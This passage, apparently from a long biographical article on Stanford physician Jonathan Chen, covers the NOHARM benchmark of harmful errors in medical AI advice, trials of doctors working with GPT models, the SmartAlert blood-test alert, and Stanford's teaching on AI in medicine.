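Buckley and colleagues then showed GPT-5 the cases a little at a time. With about 40 words, it earned at least 80% of the available points on all four diagnosis cases they tried and on four of five management questions. The cases were not on the internet, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect that some questions reveal the important details and that the scoring may reward good guesses. If so, a score of 92% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can reason through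 a patient's history.

Using cases from actual emergency department records addresses part of the objection. Buckley and colleagues also regraded a Beth Israel Deaconess study that used such cases. In it, OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed patients about as well as internal medicine physicians did at each stage from arrival to admission. But a correct diagnosis on paper doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

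### NOHARM

Many of these studies came out of the ARISE (AI Research and Science Evaluation) Network, which began in 2024 to run trials across several medical centres, often comparing doctors, AI, and doctors with AI. Goh is its executive director, and Chen and Rodman lead it with him. The three and Peter Brodeur also led *The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 report meant to help clinicians and policymakers tell real progress from hype, according to the Stanford Department of Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026).

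The network's work on harm grew out of a prototype for an AI consultation service. Before trying it on patients, Chen's group wanted to make sure its advice would not injure anyone, but found this hard to check. Chen compares the problem to that of a bright student who knows everything but cannot tell which mistakes are dangerous.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test for harm. David Wu is a dermatology resident at Harvard, and Rodman, Chen and Goh were the senior authors. The researchers selected ten cases from each of ten specialties from Stanford's electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The clinical questions are real, but the researchers changed details such as exact ages and test results to protect the patients. In 61% of the cases, reviewers also adjusted the specialist's advice or filled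 in missing information.

Eight language models proposed good and bad ways to handle each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated every option on a scale from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

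An accurate answer can still be dangerous if it omits something urgent. In an invented case, a 72-year-old has a new headache, pain on chewing and blurred vision. A model correctly lists giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness within days, as the likely cause. It recommends blood tests and a biopsy but does not mention starting treatment.

| Option | Rating | Weight | In the answer? |
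|---|---|---|---|
| Start high-dose steroids today | 9 | 24 | No |
| Blood tests for inflammation | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Biopsy of an artery at the temple | 8 | 8 | Yes |

A harm of omission is an injury caused by failing to recommend something the patient needed. For example, a model's diagnosis and all its recommendations may be correct, but the patient could still go blind while waiting for a biopsy because of what the model left out.

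The weights are those of the current version of NOHARM, in which a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, here 16/16, or 100%. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate options that it included, here 16/40, or 40%. The final score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57

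Without the weights, recall would be two-thirds and F1 would be 0.80, which would make the answer look much safer than it is.

A model can also cause harm by recommending the wrong thing. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the reaction as severe but advised giving the next dose with extra drugs and monitoring. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

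### How often the models went wrong

In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. The worst made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Offering only reassurance would have led to such an error in about 29% of cases, so every model was safer than doing nothing. These percentages measure errors that could harm a patient if a doctor followed the advice without adding anything to it, not actual injuries.

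Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, but only half of all harmful errors. If options had been chosen at random, 64% of severe errors would still have been omissions, so much of the imbalance comes from the mix of options in the test. Chen has said that harm "was not correlated with accuracy alone", which is a little too strong, since safety scores correlated moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with two general measures of AI ability. Most of the variation in safety scores remained unexplained, which is a good enough reason to test for harm directly.

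Ten internal medicine physicians also worked through 30 of the cases, with internet access but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on safety (7.0 to 12.5), and the physicians outscored the weakest models by a wider margin. Ten physicians is a small sample of generalists, and the cases were ones that a primary care doctor had thought worth sending to a specialist.

The 1,100 items in the 2026 version are the same 100 cases plus ten variants of each, with added details that should not change the advice. The variants test whether a model is easily distracted, rather than covering a wider range of patients. Wu and colleagues ran 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across systems, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools did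 better than the leading general models. ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* describes a wider set of public tests, with its own ranking, that now includes NOHARM.

Comparing the two versions would be a poor way to measure progress because the scoring must have changed. The rate for doing nothing rose from about 29% to 37%, and doing nothing cannot have become more dangerous in a year.

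Language models from Google now grade the answers. They agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but they are strict and often count a step as omitted if the answer only implies it. This could favour long answers, but the ranking hardly changed when Wu and colleagues penalised length. Length still matters to a busy doctor, however. In *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another project that Chen helped supervise, OpenAI's o3 model listed 92% of the information specialists wanted in a referral, but only 60% when limited to the length of the specialists' own lists.

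Several of the researchers also have ties to companies whose models they rank. Goh and Rodman consult for Google, and Wu for Google DeepMind and Meta. Graders from Google and Anthropic both ranked OpenAI's models ahead, which is some evidence against the most obvious concern, that the rankings favor companies with ties to the researchers.

### Doctors with GPT-5.4

The 2026 version includes a new randomised study, which is a better guide to current models than the GPT-4 trials. In April 2026, 101 attending physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They used ordinary references for two cases, ordinary references and a GPT-5.4 chat window for another two, and anything they wanted, including commercial medical AI, for the last two. The researchers varied the order and scored the plans the same way as the models' answers.

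AI assistance significantly improved the plans, but many physicians made little use of it. Those who opened a conversation sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with a better score. The physicians left many good recommendations from the transcripts out of their plans. Physicians who used AI scored better than those who did not, though they may have been more careful or had easier cases.

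Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's, as Chen's version of the theorem predicts. This suggests that doctors and models miss different things. But no physician worked that way, and accepting every suggestion would mean giving up the judgement that is a doctor's job.

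A second model can also check the first. In the 2025 version, the best teams of three models scored 8 points higher on safety than the best single models. The 2026 results were less consistent, and teams improved only when a strong model made the final decision.

Chen has kept the stronger version of the theorem but added a condition. In April 2026, Payne and colleagues proposed that a health system that keeps learning and improving how people and AI work together will outperform "humans or AI alone". This is a reasonable goal for the field, but it is hard to test as a prediction, because if doctors with AI again fail to outperform AI alone, a defender can always reply that the system has not improved enough yet.

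## Present posts at Stanford

Chen is an associate professor of medicine at Stanford, a practising hospital physician, head of the HealthRex research group, and Stanford's Director for Medical Education in Artificial Intelligence. A biography published by the California Telehealth Resource Center lists his affiliations as the Division of Computational Medicine, the Division of Hospital Medicine, the Clinical Excellence Research Center, and Biomedical Data Science.

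Chen is an associate professor, though some Stanford web pages still give his earlier rank of assistant professor, which he received in 2017. Armitage's *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (2025) used the old rank in February. Around the end of that year, *Multiple Reasoning Models and the Future of AI Chatbots*, an episode of the podcast JAMA Plus AI Conversations, introduced him as an associate professor, so he was probably promoted in between. The Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science's annual report, *Advancing Precision Health and Medicine Through Artificial Intelligence and Biomedical Data* (2026), also gives the newer rank and lists him among the department's secondary faculty.

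Chen rehearses with a chatbot before he talks to a dying patient about whether to insert a feeding tube, according to Kolata (2026) in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*. He plays the patient while the chatbot plays the doctor, and then they swap. He finds this uncomfortable because the chatbot is so good at finding ways to talk to patients.

His research group aims to combine human and artificial intelligence to "deliver better care than either". The GPT-4 trials did not support this stronger version of the theorem. The group posts its working rules online in the HealthRex wiki. In a 2024 version, Chen asks members to check in with him every week or two and to post their goals, progress and problems each Monday. Members lead a group meeting about once a quarter, and he advises them to talk for no more than half of it. Anyone changing the group's code must first run the full set of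 tests, much as Chen and Baldi did with their chemistry rules.

### From informatics to computational medicine

The unit Chen joined in 2017 was called Biomedical Informatics Research for most of its nearly forty years. In December 2025 it became the Division of Computational Medicine. Handler (2025) gives several reasons for the change in *Constructing the Future of Health*. Many people don't know what "informatics" means. Mark Musen, the director, thinks the new name better reflects the division's close ties to the hospital. Purvesh Khatri, a professor there, says biomedical informatics tends to stop before it reaches patient care. Chen welcomed the new name because it describes "in plain language, what we've been doing all along".

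Khatri's complaint applies to OrderRex, which Chen's group tested on old records and simulated cases but not on patients in the hospital. SmartAlert, a newer project, runs inside the hospital's live record system.

### SmartAlert

Doctors often order blood tests to repeat every day, and the testing can continue long after the results have stabilised. This costs money and can harm patients. Jason Hom explained in Stanford Medicine's *Is that blood test really necessary* (2019) that waking patients in the early hours to draw blood can make them delirious, and that frequent tests can remove enough blood to cause anaemia.

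Chen and Hom were then working on a forerunner of SmartAlert. They used records from Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco and the University of Michigan to predict which tests would come back normal. Over three years at Stanford, doctors had repeated one of the 20 most common tests within 24 hours nearly 800,000 times. Some of those repeats could hardly have shown anything new, such as those of glycated haemoglobin, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over two or three months.

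SmartAlert started with the complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets. It works as follows:

1. Every six hours, the software sends current data from the patient's electronic health record to a statistical model. The team trained the model on seven years of Stanford inpatient records.
2. The model estimates the probability that the next blood count will fall within a range that clinicians consider stable. The team interviewed 20 clinicians to agree on these ranges.
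3. If the model expects a stable result and a clinician orders the test daily or more often, an alert interrupts the order and encourages the clinician to stop the repeats.
4. The clinician can dismiss the alert and give a reason, such as an upcoming procedure or a drug that affects blood counts.

The alert does not cover intensive care or bone marrow transplant patients.

Doctors can use this prediction to decide what to change, unlike the predictions of death that Chen and Asch criticised in 2017. If a test is predicted to show nothing new, the doctor can skip it.

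*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions to eight acute care units at two hospitals from August 2024 to March 2025. Chen is the last author. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a 15% reduction.

This is stronger evidence than anything Chen's group had for OrderRex, because doctors changed what they did for real patients. The pilot counted tests, though, and did not establish that patients slept better or had less anaemia. Liang and colleagues found no adverse effect on their safety measures. The main risk is missing a problem that a cancelled test would have revealed, such as a slow bleed. Such cases should be rare among patients who seem stable, so a pilot of this size could fail to detect a small increase in them.

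### How much does the prediction add?

Results from the first months of use, which overlap with the pilot, suggest that the model itself may contribute less than the 15% figure implies. In Acharya, Liang and colleagues, in *Impact of a Machine Learning-Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering*, the model predicted a stable result 74% of the time, and 87% of those predictions were correct. But when it did not predict a stable result, the count was still stable about 72% of the time. For every 100 blood counts, that works out roughly as follows:

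| | Count was stable | Count was not stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted stable | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Model did not predict stable | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

A doctor who assumed that every count would be stable would be right 83% of the time. Relying on SmartAlert's predictions of stability would raise that only to 87%. Chen and Asch had raised this problem of obvious cases in 2017.

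SmartAlert may therefore work largely as a well-timed reminder. The pilot cannot confirm or rule this out, because it compared the alert with no visible alert. A better test of the machine learning would compare SmartAlert with a simple reminder that appears whenever someone orders daily blood counts. The accuracy figures also leave out patients who had no further blood count, because nobody could check the predictions for them.

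The early results showed a larger effect than the full pilot. Repeat testing within 28 hours was 29% lower with the visible alert, but only 146 patients were in that group, compared with 489 in the group whose alerts stayed hidden. Some doctors may have postponed the test instead of cancelling it, which would make the effect look smaller after 52 hours. The early figure is also the share of patients who had another test, while the full pilot's figure is the number of tests.

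Handler describes SmartAlert much more broadly, as a system that anticipates what diagnosis or treatment a patient needs, and says it is already spreading across the hospital. The trial covered only one kind of blood test. Acharya and colleagues planned to extend the alert to basic chemistry panels, another common set of daily tests.

Stanford's ChatEHR is a separate project, led by Nigam Shah's data science team. More than 5,000 doctors and nurses have access to it, and they can use it to ask a language model about a patient's whole record, summarise the record or draft documents. Users can ask ChatEHR almost anything, whereas SmartAlert automatically answers one narrow question. Some ChatEHR functions also run automatically. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes a pilot in which a language model reads clinical notes and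 picks out possible infections after surgery for specialists to review.

Chen had wanted something like ChatEHR from the start. He told the Stanford Department of Medicine that his first thought about ChatGPT was that he wanted it attached to the medical record. Privacy, security and engineering problems made that difficult. He thinks AI summaries of records are promising but not quite ready for routine use.

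### Teaching doctors to use AI

Chen jokes that he tried hard not to become an educator, although he had already developed Reaction Explorer during his doctorate. Reena Thomas, a neurologist and Stanford's senior associate dean of medical education, recruited him to direct its teaching on AI. When they met, she told him he was there to apply for the job, not for advice.

Chen gives the team an outline, and his colleagues do much of the detailed work of reviewing the literature and designing the curriculum. Dong-han Yao and Shivam Vedak are associate directors, and several current and former clinical informatics fellows also take part. Contributors listed in AAMC's *Stanford AI Medical Education Curriculum and Teaching Resources* include specialists in emergency medicine, children's infectious diseases and anaesthesia, as well as staff from the education company Sketchy Medicine. (The AAMC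 is the Association of American Medical Colleges.)

In autumn 2025, Stanford became one of the first US medical schools to require AI training for all its medical and physician assistant students, according to WNYC's *How AI is Changing Medicine*. The school also offers a leadership course for people already working in healthcare, which combines online study and live discussions with two days on campus (Stanford Department of Medicine, 2026). In making the case for the course, Chen argues that AI has to be trustworthy in real settings as well as useful.

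Some of the teaching ideas come from students. At Stanford's first symposium on AI in medical education, in June 2025, first-year student Mitra Alikhani demonstrated three tools she had found herself and used for tasks such as making flashcards and practising patient interviews. Chen thought hers was one of the best presentations of the day.

### Homework and closed-book exams

Chen has also seen AI get in the way of learning. In some Stanford medical school classes, he says, students did very well on their medical reasoning homework but much worse than earlier classes on the closed-book exams. He thinks they obviously had AI do the homework and never learned the material. In his view, homework is meant to make students struggle, because that is how they learn.

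Chen was recalling this in an interview, not reporting a study, and he gave no scores or class sizes. A harder exam or a change in teaching could also explain the drop. The evidence that Reaction Explorer helped students was also only a correlation. But students had to work out an answer before that program graded it, whereas a chatbot will write the whole answer.

Stanford bars students from using AI on an assignment unless the instructor allows it. Chen objects that nobody can enforce this rule. It is also unfair to honest students, who must follow the honour code knowing that their classmates ignore it. His team has moved towards treating homework as ungraded practice and relying on closed-book exams for grades. This removes the reward for handing in a chatbot's work, but students can still skip the practice, and the poor exam results suggest that some will.

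Chen prefers a principle he found in other schools' policies that students may use a tool once they have shown they can do the task without it. The reasoning is that doctors can use AI to recall facts but cannot judge its advice if they never learned the subject. A student who has never worked out a treatment plan would have trouble noticing that a chatbot's plan leaves out an urgent drug.

Chen admits that this principle is also hard to enforce. A teacher who can't tell whether a student used a chatbot at home also can't tell whether the student was ready to use one. Schools could require students to pass a closed-book exam first, which would work fairly well for diagnostic reasoning but less well for skills that take months of repetition. Passing once also doesn't guarantee that a student will keep the skill after handing the task to a machine.

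Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Chen expects them to be routine within five years, so new doctors will need to know how to use them. But students and junior doctors also learn to plan treatment by writing notes, and he asks how they will learn if AI always does it for them. The question was still open in June 2026, when Stanford's second symposium included a debate that SUpost (2026) advertised as covering whether learners should use such tools.

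Chen sometimes performs magic tricks in his lectures to show why judgement matters. An audience can see something that looks real and still be wrong about what happened. AI-generated pictures, videos and medical notes pose the same problem, because looking polished is no longer a sign of being true. He advises checking AI output more carefully when more is at stake. If an AI system recommends surgery, a doctor should go back to the evidence. Chen would worry much less about whether to give antibiotics for five days or seven, since the result will probably be about the same.
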